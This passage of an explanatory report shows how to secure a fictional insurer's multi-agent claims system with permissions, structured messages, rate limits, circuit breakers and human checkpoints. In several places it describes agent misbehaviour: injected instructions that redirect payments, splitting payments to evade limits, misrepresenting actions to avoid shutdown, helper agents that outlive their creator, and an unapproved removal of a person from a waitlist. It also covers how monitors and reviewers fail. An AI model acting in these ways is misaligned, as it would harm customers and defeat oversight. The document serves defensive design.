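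Separate memory makes some tasks harder. An assessment agent that sees one claim at a time cannot detect that five customers have submitted the same photograph of a dented door. The insurer could let the agent run a fixed database query, such as whether an image has appeared in an earlier claim, that returns only yes or no. This allows the check without exposing other customers' files, but someone has to think of the query in advance.

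### Structured messages

A structured message has fixed, labelled fields instead of free text. Reid and colleagues explain the benefit using the example of a travel-booking assistant. A contractor asks a company chatbot to book a trip to Sydney the following week for a conference, with two nights in a hotel near the venue. The chatbot looks up the conference and passes the request to a booking agent.

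In one version, the chatbot writes an accurate plain-text summary that doesn't mention where the contractor lives or which class to book. The booking agent reads the summary correctly but assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually true, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. In the other version, the chatbot fills in a form with fields for the departure airport, destination, date and cabin class. Two fields are empty, so the booking agent stops and asks the chatbot to find out.

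Reid and colleagues admit that the plain-text system may seem badly designed, but real systems have similar trouble. They cite engineers at the software platform GitHub who blamed unreliable coordination on "missing structure, not model capability".

The insurer can fix its deductible error in the same way. Instead of writing a sentence about a $1,150 repair, the intake agent enters the amount in a field called "repair cost before deductible". Ordinary software takes the $350 deductible from the policy database and calculates the $800 payment. Software between the agents should also reject any message with a missing or impossible value, because an agent might otherwise ignore the problem and continue.

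Such software checks only the form of a message, so a correctly formatted message can still cause failures. The chatbot could guess an airport to avoid leaving the field empty, and the booking agent would proceed. The insurer's intake agent could misread $1,150 as $1,750. A field for "other comments" can let misunderstandings and malicious instructions back in. Designers can reduce guessing by accepting "unknown" as an answer and requiring a source for each value, such as a page of the customer's bill. Agents from different organisations may also give the same field different meanings, so they need to agree on vocabulary as well as format.

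### Why rules belong outside the prompt

A deployer could try to achieve much of this with instructions in the agent's prompt, such as "Never pay an account that is not on file." Such instructions are easy to write and often work, but the model receives them as text, together with the customer's documents and other agents' messages. An attacker can add text that contradicts the instructions, and the deployer cannot be sure which will have more influence on the output. Explicit privacy instructions did not stop the leaks from meeting summaries described earlier.

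A rule in the payment system applies however the model interprets it. If the account number in a request differs from the one on file, the system rejects the payment, whether the agent made a mistake, followed an attacker's instructions or found what looked like a good reason for the change. An auditor can test the rule with a few fake payments and expect the same result tomorrow, whereas a model given the rule in a prompt may not follow it every time.

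A fixed rule can check whether two account numbers match, but it cannot easily determine whether a paragraph in a repair bill describes damage or tries to manipulate an agent. *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* (2026) similarly proposes a design that enforces fixed constraints before and after every action and treats the safety of what the text means as a separate problem, with different protections and limits.

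Deployers therefore still need filters that use a language model to judge meaning, for example to spot malicious instructions or confidential details in a letter. These filters miss some attacks. Reid and colleagues cite a study of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, that found 506 attempted prompt injections in 72 hours, 60 of them duplicate posts from one actor. A filter that caught 99% of them would still let about five through. Filters can also stop honest customers. If one wrongly flagged 1% of the insurer's claims, staff would have 20 extra claims a day to examine.

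Checking a source once is not enough either. Moltbook at one point let people edit existing posts without logging in, so an attacker could change a post after a filter had approved it. The insurer should store its own copy of each document and use that copy in every later step.

Filters work best in front of an agent that can do little harm. Reid and colleagues describe having an agent with no power to act read untrusted text and rewrite it for the others. The rewriting may remove an attack, and if the attack takes over that agent, it gains no useful permissions. The six agencies also suggest having a second agent check new tasks against policy before the first carries them out. If both run on the same model, though, the same attack may work on both.

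### The insurer's new design

In the original design, the payment agent read the case notes to find out where to send the money. The insurer now removes that access and gives each agent only what the table allows.

| Agent | Can read | Can do | Cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | The form and documents for one claim | Fill in the claim record | Reach the internet, other claims or the payment system |
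| Assessment | The claim record and the policy | Decide what the policy covers and order a payment | Send money or change the customer's account |
| Payment | The payment order and its permit | Pay the account on file | Read anything the claimant wrote |
| Checking | The documents, record, policy and payment order | Hold or return a claim | Send money or edit the record |

A false account number in a repair bill can no longer reach the payment system, which closes Gap A in the insurer's risk assessment. Doing the calculation in ordinary software closes Gap B.

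The assessment agent remains a weak point. It needs the customer's description of the accident to decide whether the policy covers it, so the claim record has to include some of the customer's own words. Those words might lead the agent to approve a claim it should reject, and the payment agent would then receive a valid order and pay it. The permit limits the loss to what the policy allows and restricts payment to a known customer, who is easier to trace than a stranger with a new account. For large claims, the insurer still needs a person to look at the evidence.

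The payment agent now has almost nothing to decide, so it may not need to be an agent. Reid and colleagues advise against using an autonomous agent where a simpler workflow would do. Ordinary software could make the routine payments, leaving the agent to handle exceptions such as a transfer the bank rejects.

### What the layers cost

The restrictions reduce what agents can do. An assessment agent that cannot search the web won't discover that a garage's prices are double the local average, and an agent limited to a fixed set of fields may lose the odd detail that exposes a fraud. Nobody seems to have measured this loss well for complete systems. *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* argues that its constraints would stop particular attacks, but leaves it to future work to test how effective they are and how much they reduce performance.

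The delay depends mostly on what does the checking. Suppose handling a claim takes 30 actions, with a check before and after each one. If each check is a database lookup that takes a tenth of a second, the claim takes six seconds longer, which customers are unlikely to notice. If each check is a three-second call to a language model, the claim takes three minutes longer and the insurer pays for 60 extra calls. This is another reason to use fixed rules wherever they are good enough.

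Engineering effort is probably the larger expense. Staff have to define the message formats, issue and replace keys, maintain the lists of approved addresses and update all of these when the business changes. A permission that is slightly too narrow stops legitimate work, and a team with a backlog of 300 claims will be tempted to grant broad access as a stopgap. The insurer should therefore make it quick to request a narrow exception that expires automatically. Otherwise, its staff will give agents overly broad access, like that of the procurement agent in the six agencies' scenario.

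Some systems don't need every layer. An agent that only summarises public reports, for example, can manage with its own identity and read-only access. A firm with a small budget should start by restricting permissions for the actions that are hardest to undo, because those restrictions limit the damage even if every other layer fails.

Agents that create other agents are a harder problem, one that money and effort alone won't solve. Reid and colleagues say that mature standards can already link an agent to an accountable owner. But common login standards were developed for people and long-lived applications, and they do not yet fully handle a chain in which one agent creates another, which creates a third. If an agent creates five helpers and each helper creates five more, one request produces 31 agents. At 2,000 claims a day, the registry would have to add and remove 62,000 identities daily,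 each with narrower permissions than its creator's and an owner who probably doesn't know it exists.

Some of these agents may also keep running with valid credentials after the agent that created them has stopped. Short expiry times and limits on how many agents can run at once help. Until the standards improve, a deployer that doesn't need agents to create other agents should turn the feature off, as the insurer has.

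## Rate limits, circuit breakers and shutdown

The insurer's permits limit the size and destination of each payment, but not the number of payments. If a software fault made the agents reopen last year's claims and pay them all again, every payment would still carry a valid permit, stay within the policy's limit and go to the customer's account on file. A rate limit, which caps the number or total value of actions in a given time, would slow the payments. A circuit breaker would stop them by halting activity automatically when a measured quantity crosses a threshold.

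### What to limit

| Quantity | Possible limit at the insurer | Failure it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 300 payments an hour | An agent that repeats itself |
| Money | $240,000 an hour | A smaller number of large wrong payments |
| Messages | Six between assessment and checking per claim | Two agents that pass a claim back and forth |
| Computing | $2 of model use per claim | Endless replanning |
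| Running agents | 20 copies of each approved agent, no new kinds | Uncontrolled growth |
| Depth of delegation | One step, from assessment to payment | Chains of authority that nobody can follow |

The insurer needs to limit both the number and the total value of payments. If it limited only the number, 300 payments of $5,000 would send out $1.5 million in an hour. Adding the value limit would stop these payments after 48.

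Limits on messages and computing catch agents that keep working without making progress. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend rate limits that interrupt long-running tasks. IMDA describes a working example at Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company whose agent fills in security questionnaires. Two automatic checks grade each draft, and the software ends the run if no draft passes both within three attempts.

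A single budget for a whole group can also cause problems. Reid and colleagues describe agents that share a daily allowance of calls to an outside service. No agent has a reason to save any of it, so the allowance runs out early and every agent stalls, including those that used little. Giving each agent its own limit within the total avoids this.

When agents can create other agents, the total grows quickly with each level. With five helpers per agent, the 31 agents in the earlier example become 156 with a third level of helpers and 781 with a fourth. Reid and colleagues recommend a ceiling on how many agents can run at once.

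### How a limiter works

A common method is the token-bucket algorithm, in which software keeps a count of imaginary tokens and each action uses one up. For a limit of 300 payments an hour, it could work like this:

1. The bucket starts full, with ten tokens.
2. The software adds a token every 12 seconds (3,600 seconds ÷ 300), unless the bucket already holds ten.
3. Each payment removes one token.
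4. If the bucket is empty, the payment waits for the next token or the software refuses it.

The insurer normally pays one claim every 18 seconds, and a new token arrives every 12 seconds, so customers rarely wait. A runaway agent would use up the ten tokens almost at once and could then pay only one claim every 12 seconds.

A second bucket can limit the dollar amount of payments in the same way. It gains $4,000 of allowance a minute, holds at most $8,000, and loses the amount of each payment the insurer makes. A payment of more than $8,000 could never pass, so a person would have to review it.

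The size of the bucket determines how large a burst can get through. If a bucket holds *B* tokens and gains *r* tokens an hour, at most *B* + *rt* actions can pass in *t* hours. A counter that resets every hour is much weaker. An agent could make 300 payments at 10:59 and 300 more at 11:00, sending $480,000 in two minutes without breaking the hourly limit.

### The loss ceiling

A rate limit lets the insurer work out the most it can lose before anyone stops a fault. If *V* is the value that may leave in an hour and *T* is the time in hours that it takes to detect the fault and halt the payments, the ceiling is:

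*L* = *V* × *T*

With a limit of $240,000 an hour and a halt after 15 minutes, the insurer can lose $240,000 × 0.25 = $60,000. A full bucket at the start could add up to $8,000. An agent with no limit that made 6,000 average payments an hour would send out $4.8 million an hour, or $1.2 million before the halt.

This holds only if the limit covers every payment. If each copy of the payment agent keeps its own count, ten copies can together make 3,000 payments an hour, and the ceiling rises to $600,000 although no copy has exceeded its limit. Restarting a copy might also reset its count. The payment system therefore has to keep one count for all copies. It should check and reduce the count in a single step, because two requests that arrive together could otherwise both use the last token.

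The time to halt is usually the less certain of the two numbers. A rate limit doesn't halt the agents by itself, so if nobody noticed the fault during a ten-hour day, the insurer could lose $2.4 million while staying within its limit. The limit also wouldn't affect agents that make mistakes at their usual speed. They pay out $160,000 an hour on an ordinary day, and that figure would be the same even if half the payments were wrong.

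### How a circuit breaker trips and resets

A circuit breaker can measure things other than speed. The insurer's breaker could trip if the checking agent returned more than 10% of claims in 15 minutes, if the payment system received a second order for a claim it had already paid, or if the token bucket stayed empty for five minutes.

The terms come from electrical wiring, so a closed breaker lets payments through and an open one blocks them. The software keeps measuring while the breaker is closed. When a measurement crosses its threshold, the breaker opens and the payment system refuses every new request. After a pause, the breaker moves to a half-open state and lets a few trial requests through. It closes if they succeed and opens again if they fail.

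In ordinary software, a circuit breaker often resets automatically after a few minutes. That works when the cause was an overloaded bank server, which may well have recovered by then. But if the agents are paying old claims again, waiting won't fix the fault, and an automatic reset would restart the losses. A person should find the cause before the breaker is reset. The insurer could then test the agents on 20 old claims with known answers and have staff check their work on 20 live claims before returning to full speed.

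A circuit breaker can stop part of a system and leave the rest running. IMDA suggests matching the response to the alert, with options ranging from a scheduled review to a temporary halt until someone has looked, or termination and a fallback. The six cyber agencies recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. The insurer could use such a rule to cut off payments while the intake agent continues to accept claims.

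### Knight Capital

Stock markets have much longer experience with fast automated systems that can lose money. The best-known failure was at Knight Capital, a US broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in listed US shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, described it in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. The new code reused an on/off setting that had once activated a function Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. That function used a counter to track when an order was complete. Knight moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 and didn't retest the function.

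On 1 August, seven servers handled orders correctly. On the eighth server, the setting activated the old function, which kept sending orders because it no longer registered when they were complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short. It lost over $460 million. The loss brought the firm close to bankruptcy, and the SEC fined it $12 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

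Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails about the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read such messages. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control stopped the router when the account exceeded it. Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen that didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

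Engineers then made things worse by trying to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old function there too. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. In terms of the loss ceiling, Knight had no effective *V*, and its engineers lengthened *T* by looking for the cause before stopping the losses.

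### What the trading rules require

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this, the market access rule (15c3-5), which the SEC adopted in November 2010. It requires brokers to block orders that would exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds, and to catch orders that are duplicates or have the wrong price or size. A broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

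In its reviews, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It didn't consider what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the controls complied, and nobody noticed the difference. A yearly review of an agent system could fail in the same way if it started from a list of existing limits, so reviewers should start from the actions that could do harm and look for any that have no limit.

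*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, contains the EU's rules on algorithmic trading, which the UK kept after leaving the EU. Before a firm deploys a trading algorithm, it must set limits on the price, value and number of orders, the size of positions, and the number of financial instruments and trading venues. Every year the firm must assess its systems, write a validation report and fix any deficiencies. Internal auditors, if the firm has them, check the report, and senior managers approve it.

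RTS 6 also requires firms to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders at any or all venues. To do this selectively, a firm must always know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. Compliance staff must either have access to the function or be able at all times to reach someone who does. The European Securities and Markets Authority calls an effective kill function essential for managing risk and keeping markets orderly (*Kill functionality*, 2017).

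US exchanges normally stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. At 20%, trading ends for the day. The thresholds were higher, starting at 10%, during the Flash Crash of May 2010, which Reid and colleagues say temporarily wiped about $1 trillion off US shares. The market fell very fast, but not quite far enough to trigger a halt.

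### What carries over to AI agents

Much of the engineering carries over directly. Knight checked orders before they reached the router but had too few checks on what came out, and the SEC noted that it could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The insurer can likewise compare payments with open claims. If 212 claims produce 213 payments, the payment system can block the extra one without analysing what the agents were doing. Like Knight, the insurer also needs a written rule on when to disconnect and someone on duty with the authority to do it.

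Other parts carry over less well, because a trading error shows up in prices, quantities and positions that software can measure immediately. If an agent sends customers letters that misstate what their policies cover, a limiter can count the letters but can't detect the errors. The rate limit still caps how many customers receive one, but the letters are hard to value in dollars, so the firm may have to base its ceiling on the number of people affected.

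A language-model agent that reaches a limit may look for another way to finish its task, such as splitting a large payment into several small ones or passing it to another agent, whereas a trading algorithm simply stops. The six agencies warn that some AI systems may misrepresent their actions to avoid constraint or shutdown. The rate limit and the shutdown switch should therefore work without the agent's cooperation, so a prompt that tells an agent to stop after 300 payments does not count as a rate limit.

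Most businesses, however, have more time than Knight did. With a limit, the insurer's worst case is $4,000 a minute, which gives a person a realistic chance to intervene. The insurer can also tolerate delays that a trader can't.

### Stopping without making things worse

Turning off an agent mid-task can cause new errors. Suppose the payment agent has sent the bank an instruction to pay $800 but hasn't yet recorded the payment when the breaker opens. After the restart, the claim still looks unpaid, and the agent pays it again. To prevent this, the payment system should record each instruction before sending it, include the claim number as a reference, and check with the bank on the status of any unfinished payment before retrying it.

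If the danger allows time, the insurer should stop new work and let current tasks finish. If not, it can cancel the agents' credentials, which is faster but leaves staff to sort out unfinished tasks. Someone should decide in advance which faults call for which kind of stop, because engineers under pressure may otherwise do what Knight's engineers did.

Rollback means returning a system to an earlier state that worked. Reid and colleagues recommend saving checkpoints during long tasks for this purpose, and the six agencies advise keeping earlier versions of agents. But linked agents have to be rolled back together. If last week's update changed the meaning of "repair cost" from the full bill to the amount after the deductible, and staff restored only the intake agent, the old deductible error would return. Knight also rolled back its system when it removed the new code, but the earlier version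 contained the fault.

Rollback also can't recover money that has left the bank. To limit this problem, the insurer can hold every payment for 30 minutes, which few customers would notice. If staff stop a fault within 15 minutes, they can cancel all the wrong payments. If they take 45 minutes, as Knight did, only the payments from the first 15 minutes have gone out, and the loss is $60,000 instead of $180,000. For payments, a short delay may be more useful than a tighter limit. It doesn't help with actions that have to happen immediately, such as answering a customer.

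Halting one agent affects those that depend on it. In the insurer's design, the checking agent can hold a claim or return it. If that agent stops, nothing gets held and every payment goes out unchecked. The payment system should wait for the checking agent's explicit clearance, so that a halt blocks payments. Agents waiting for a halted agent also need to be told clearly that it has stopped. Otherwise they may keep retrying, or make up an answer as in the six-agency scenario.

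To keep agents from running after the one that created them has stopped, Reid and colleagues call for recursive shutdown, in which an agent that shuts down passes the signal to every agent it created, and those agents do the same. Since a crashed agent can't send a signal, Reid and colleagues also recommend giving each agent a fixed time limit, after which it shuts down automatically.

A three-hour halt also leaves a backlog of 600 claims. After the restart, the insurer can pay 300 claims an hour while 200 new ones arrive, so it needs another six hours to catch up. During that time the agents run at their limit, and a breaker set to trip when the token bucket is empty would trip again. Staff need a planned restart and a way to handle urgent claims by hand in the meantime. IMDA warns that people may lose the skills to do this once agents have taken over the work.

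### Setting the thresholds

A firm can work backwards from the loss it is willing to accept. Suppose the insurer's chief risk officer accepts a loss of at most $30,000 from a single fault. With a payment limit of $240,000 an hour, the insurer would have to halt payments within seven and a half minutes. If detection takes 15 minutes, the limit would have to fall to $120,000 an hour, below the $160,000 an hour the insurer pays out on a normal day. The insurer would then have to detect faults faster or hold payments for longer. This calculation is useful mainly because it exposes such conflicts before launch.

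Some tasks allow much tighter limits because the right total is known in advance. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. According to IMDA, the company caps each month's bank transfer at the sum of base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware outside the agent blocks any transfer above the cap. The insurer can't predict its claims as precisely, so it needs more room above the average.

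Tight thresholds cause false alarms. A ten-hour day has 40 periods of 15 minutes, so a year of 250 working days has 10,000. If the breaker trips by mistake in 1% of these periods, it stops the business 100 times a year. If real faults occur twice a year, about 98% of the alarms are false, and staff will probably learn to reset the breaker without investigating.

Requiring two bad periods in a row would reduce false alarms to about one a year if the periods were independent. But detection would then take 30 minutes, which doubles the loss ceiling to $120,000. The periods also aren't fully independent, because a hailstorm can bring a whole day of unusual claims. A better response to a storm is for a named person to raise the limit for that day, after which it returns to normal automatically. The agents should never be able to raise the limit.

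Different measures can also trigger different responses. A second payment on the same claim is almost never legitimate, so the circuit breaker can stop payments immediately. A rise in returned claims has many innocent causes, so the breaker might first halve the payment rate and alert someone. RTS 6 similarly calls for firms to calibrate their market-abuse alerts to minimise both false alarms and missed cases.

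Attackers may also exploit the thresholds. Someone who knows that the insurer normally makes 200 payments an hour and allows 300 could try to add another 100, worth $80,000, without triggering the rate limit. Reid and colleagues advise platforms that ration a shared resource to keep the trigger conditions secret from participants, and the insurer has the same reason to keep its own thresholds out of its agents' prompts. An attacker could also file hundreds of fake claims to trip the breaker and shut the insurer down, which is harder if each customer has a separate limit.

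### Should a regulator publish the numbers?

A limit of $240,000 an hour suits this insurer, but it could bankrupt a small broker and would paralyse a large bank. Any single figure would be wrong for most deployers, and many would assume it was safe without checking, so RTS 6 specifies what trading firms must limit but not the amounts. Market-wide halts have published percentages because everyone in the market has to stop at the same moment. Agents that share a platform might need common limits for the same reason, but agents inside one company don't.

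Firms that set their own limits may choose ones so high that they are never reached, and supervisors may judge the same limit differently. ESMA (2026) issued a briefing on algorithmic trading in February because national supervisors' practices had diverged, including on the controls that firms apply before orders reach the market. The briefing is non-binding (law firm CMS, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*) and includes practical templates for supervisors (Central Bank of Ireland, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, 2026).

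A regulator of agent systems could publish the method with worked examples and require each deployer to show its result. For every action that can cause serious loss, the risk assessment would state the limit, the system that enforces it, the time to halt, the resulting ceiling on losses and the person who accepted that ceiling. The time to halt should be measured in a drill, because estimates from memory are likely to be optimistic. A supervisor could then compare the ceiling with the firm's capital and ask the firm to demonstrate that the limit works. A single test order above Knight's $2 million limit would have shown that it did not stop any orders, even though it would have looked strict on paper.

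## Human checkpoints

A rate limit caps what the insurer can lose on bad payments, but it doesn't distinguish fraudulent claims from honest ones. For some claims, a person still needs to look at the evidence before the insurer pays. A human checkpoint blocks an action until a person approves it. Checkpoints are easy to add, but when a system has too many, reviewers soon start approving requests without reading them.

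### Where to require approval

IMDA suggests requiring approval for four kinds of action:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final medical or legal decision
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments
- atypical actions, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- actions beyond a limit the user has set, such as purchases above a certain amount

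If the insurer applied this list literally, a person would have to approve every claim, because every successful claim ends in a payment. The insurer's own rule requires approval only for payments to new accounts and unusually large payments, which together account for about 40 claims a day. The size limit has to apply to the total paid on a claim. Otherwise, an agent could avoid review by splitting a $12,000 payment into four payments of $3,000.

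Thresholds based on money miss some harms. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reports that in August 2026, an AI assistant booking gym classes for its user removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. The user had not approved the removal, and very little money was at stake. A deployer should therefore also require approval for actions that take something away from a person outside the task.

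Some checkpoints take almost no reviewer time because normal work never triggers them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. None of the insurer's agents should make such a request, so a reviewer who receives one knows something is wrong.

The location of the control also matters. Reid and colleagues note that the harness, the software around the model, may enforce approval checkpoints. But an agent that can reach the payment system by another route can bypass those checkpoints. The insurer's payment system should therefore hold every large order until it receives an approval signed with a reviewer's own credentials.

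### Tencent's permission levels

IMDA describes how the Chinese technology company Tencent sets checkpoints for CodeBuddy, an agent its engineers use to write, test and deploy software.

| Action | Approval |
|---|---|
| Read files and list folders | None |
| Edit files | Required again in each new session |
| Run shell commands, which control the computer directly | Required once for a project or command, then permanent |
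| Request data from the network | Required |
| Use outside tools | Depends on rules that allow, ask or deny, with an extra check when a new tool server connects |

Like Dayos's tiers, these levels rate actions instead of whole systems. Users and organisations can loosen them for low-risk projects, such as an internal documentation site, and tighten them where the agent can reach passwords or live systems. Monitoring software also checks for suspicious commands and can require new approval for a type of command the user has already approved. For example, a developer who once allowed the agent to fetch a documentation page would have to approve a similar command if it also wrote an unexpected file.

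Files that an agent reads without approval may contain passwords. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that actions such as reading secrets may never appear in the code that a developer later reviews. Under Tencent's levels, the main protection against a leak is therefore requiring approval for network requests.

The permanent approvals are the weakest part of the scheme. A shell command can delete a folder as easily as list its contents, yet approval for shell commands lasts longer than approval for edits. Experience with a similar product suggests that such permissions accumulate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users of the company's coding agent had written a rule to pre-approve some shell commands, and that many of these rules allowed practically anything. IMDA gives no figures on how often Tencent's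 engineers refuse a request, so its account doesn't show how well the design works.

### What the reviewer should see

IMDA recommends short approval requests that make the risk clear, instead of long logs. Its example is CodeBuddy, which explains complex commands in plain language. It tells the user that it will copy a database, compress the copy, save it in a backup folder and leave the original unchanged. The explanation is accurate but omits who will be able to read the copy. An agent's summary leaves out whatever the agent overlooked, so a reviewer also needs the original evidence.

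For a large repair claim, the insurer's reviewer should see the garage's bill, the photographs, the policy's limit and deductible, the proposed payment and the reason the software flagged the claim. A long argument that the claim is plausible and should be paid gives the reviewer nothing to check and might do more harm than good. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises earlier research, explanations can make people rely too much on an AI system. They help when checking the answer is much easier than doing the task alone. A reviewer can check a highlighted total on the bill in seconds, for example.

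The same research found that people rely less on an AI system if they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. The insurer could have the reviewer work out the payment from the bill and the policy, then let software compare the result with the agents' figure. This takes longer, but it is feasible at 40 claims a day.

Refusing should also be as easy as approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people corrected suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system, and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort. If approval takes one click and refusal requires a written reason, the form encourages approval. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests asking for a written reason for both approvals and refusals.

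Reviewers also can't correct decisions they don't see. X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's framework, leaves shortlisting and final selection to people and trains them to notice when an agent has misjudged an unusual career. But a recruiter who reads only the top of a ranked list won't see a good candidate near the bottom. The insurer's checkpoint has the same gap. If the assessment agent wrongly rejects a claim, there is no payment to approve, so no reviewer looks at it.

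### When nobody answers

IMDA advises denying an action by default when reviewers are unreachable, or when an agent attempts something new that no approval policy covers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check that prompts the user for help after repeatedly blocking an agent. If no user is present, the software ends the process instead.

Denial is the right default for payments, but if the insurer's only reviewer is ill, the customers with the largest claims wait longest. The insurer could pass a request to a deputy after 30 minutes and to a manager after two hours. For customers who have no car while they wait, it could approve a fixed sum in advance for a rental.

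The opposite default makes sense for actions that reduce harm. If the checking agent asks to freeze a payment that looks fraudulent and nobody replies, the freeze should go ahead, because a person can lift it later but may not be able to recover the money once it is sent.

An agent might also respond to a refusal by asking another reviewer. The payment system should group all requests about the same claim so that each reviewer can see any earlier refusal.

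### How many reviewers the insurer needs

If a reviewer needs six minutes to read a claim, compare it with the policy and decide, reviewing each day's 2,000 claims would take 200 hours. That would require 25 people working eight-hour shifts.

At $50 an hour, these reviewers would cost $10,000 a day. Without a checking agent, the insurer's 59 wrong claims cost about $20,800 a day, so the reviewers would have to catch nearly half of the errors to cover their own cost. If the checking agent already catches 90% of the errors, the remaining ones cost only $2,100 a day. Full review would then cost almost five times as much as it could save.

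Reviewing a random 5% of claims takes ten hours a day, but it prevents very little. The 100 claims in the sample would include about three of the 59 wrong ones, and the other 56 would go through. Sampling is more useful for discovering that something has gone wrong. If a fault affects *k* claims, the chance that at least one of them falls in the sample is:

1 − 0.95^*k*

That chance is 5% for a single fraudulent claim. It is about 95% for a fault that causes errors in 59 claims in a day, or 78% if the reviewer recognises only half the errors. A sample is therefore likely to reveal a repeated mistake but unlikely to stop a rare, expensive one.

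The insurer can use both methods. Its reviewers could approve the 40 large or unusual payments before the money leaves, which takes four hours, and audit 100 random claims afterwards. The total is 14 hours, or about two reviewers. The random claims should come from the whole business and include rejected claims, which the payment checkpoint misses. If the insurer audited only suspicious claims, it would find more errors per hour but learn nothing about the error rate among the rest.

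Auditing after payment also keeps payments from queuing. A 5% sample produces one claim every six minutes on average, which is as fast as one person can review them. If payments had to wait for that person, any busy spell would create a backlog that lasted for the rest of the day.

### Why a late checkpoint can fail

A checkpoint just before the payment lets the reviewer see exactly what will happen, but by then several agents may have built on the same mistake. Suppose the intake agent reads a $1,400 bill as $4,100. Software subtracts the $350 deductible, the assessment agent orders a payment of $3,750, and the checking agent clears it. The reviewer sees a correct calculation, an amount within the policy's limit and a second agent's clearance, which are consistent because they all rest on the same misread figure.

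*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) warns that an agent's wrong judgement may become embedded in a chain of execution, evaluation and re-planning. Wang and colleagues found that errors tend to start early in a run. This gives later agents time to build on them.

Delegation can hide a missing authorisation in the same way. Anthropic explains that when one agent gives a task to another, the instruction replaces a user's message, so the task looks authorised to anything that monitors only the second agent. Anthropic's automated check therefore examines the task when the first agent hands it over, and the second agent's actions before the results come back.

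The insurer could add an early checkpoint where a person confirms the figures the intake agent extracted. This would catch the misread bill but none of the errors that later agents make, and two reviews take twice as long as one. A faster solution is to keep the late checkpoint, show the reviewer the original bill, and hide the checking agent's clearance until the reviewer has decided. The reviewer must also be able to send the claim back to the start. If a refusal only returns it to the assessment agent, that agent will work from the same wrong figure again.

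### Do people catch errors?

Automation bias is people's tendency to over-trust an automated system, especially one that has been reliable. It leads them to follow wrong advice and to miss problems the system didn't flag. Most experiments measure only the first error. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the US Military Academy with the general public, had people make an identification and then showed them an AI system's answer. One group switched to a wrong answer 9.0% of the time, and the other did so 3.9% of the time.

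People who approve a stream of requests seem to do much worse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. At six minutes a claim, the insurer's reviewers would reach their fiftieth claim after five hours. Nobody has shown that claims reviewers tire at the same rate, but the insurer has good reason to rotate them.

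The study has clear limitations. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was testing an automated replacement for these requests. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if something went wrong, which can make a large difference. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four involved experts working on tasks that matched their jobs. Where studies with such participants did find the bias, the evidence was much weaker.

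Data from ordinary use is more realistic but harder to interpret. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests, but a careful reviewer could have the same approval rate. About 3% of the insurer's claims are wrong before the checking agent sees them, so a perfect reviewer would approve about 97% of them. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose which mode to use, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work they were doing.

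The evidence suggests that people miss many problems when the requests they review are frequent and almost always harmless. It is much less informative about a claims specialist who examines 40 difficult cases a day, so the insurer has to test its own staff to find out how much they miss.

### Can approval rules do harm?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee governments' algorithms. Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. The policies can therefore legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can adopt a poor algorithm and point to the person who supervises it. That person may then take the blame when something goes wrong.

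The insurer's chief risk officer might likewise accept a weak assessment agent because a person approves the large claims, even though that person has only six minutes for each one and catches few errors. Without the checkpoint, the officer would have insisted on a better agent.

Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both to public review. A private insurer has no equivalent of public review, but a supervisor could ask it for the same evidence. Even a reviewer who catches one error in seven prevents some losses, but it is dangerous to rely on that reviewer to catch the other six. A checkpoint should therefore not improve a deployer's risk rating until a test has measured how many errors the reviewers catch.

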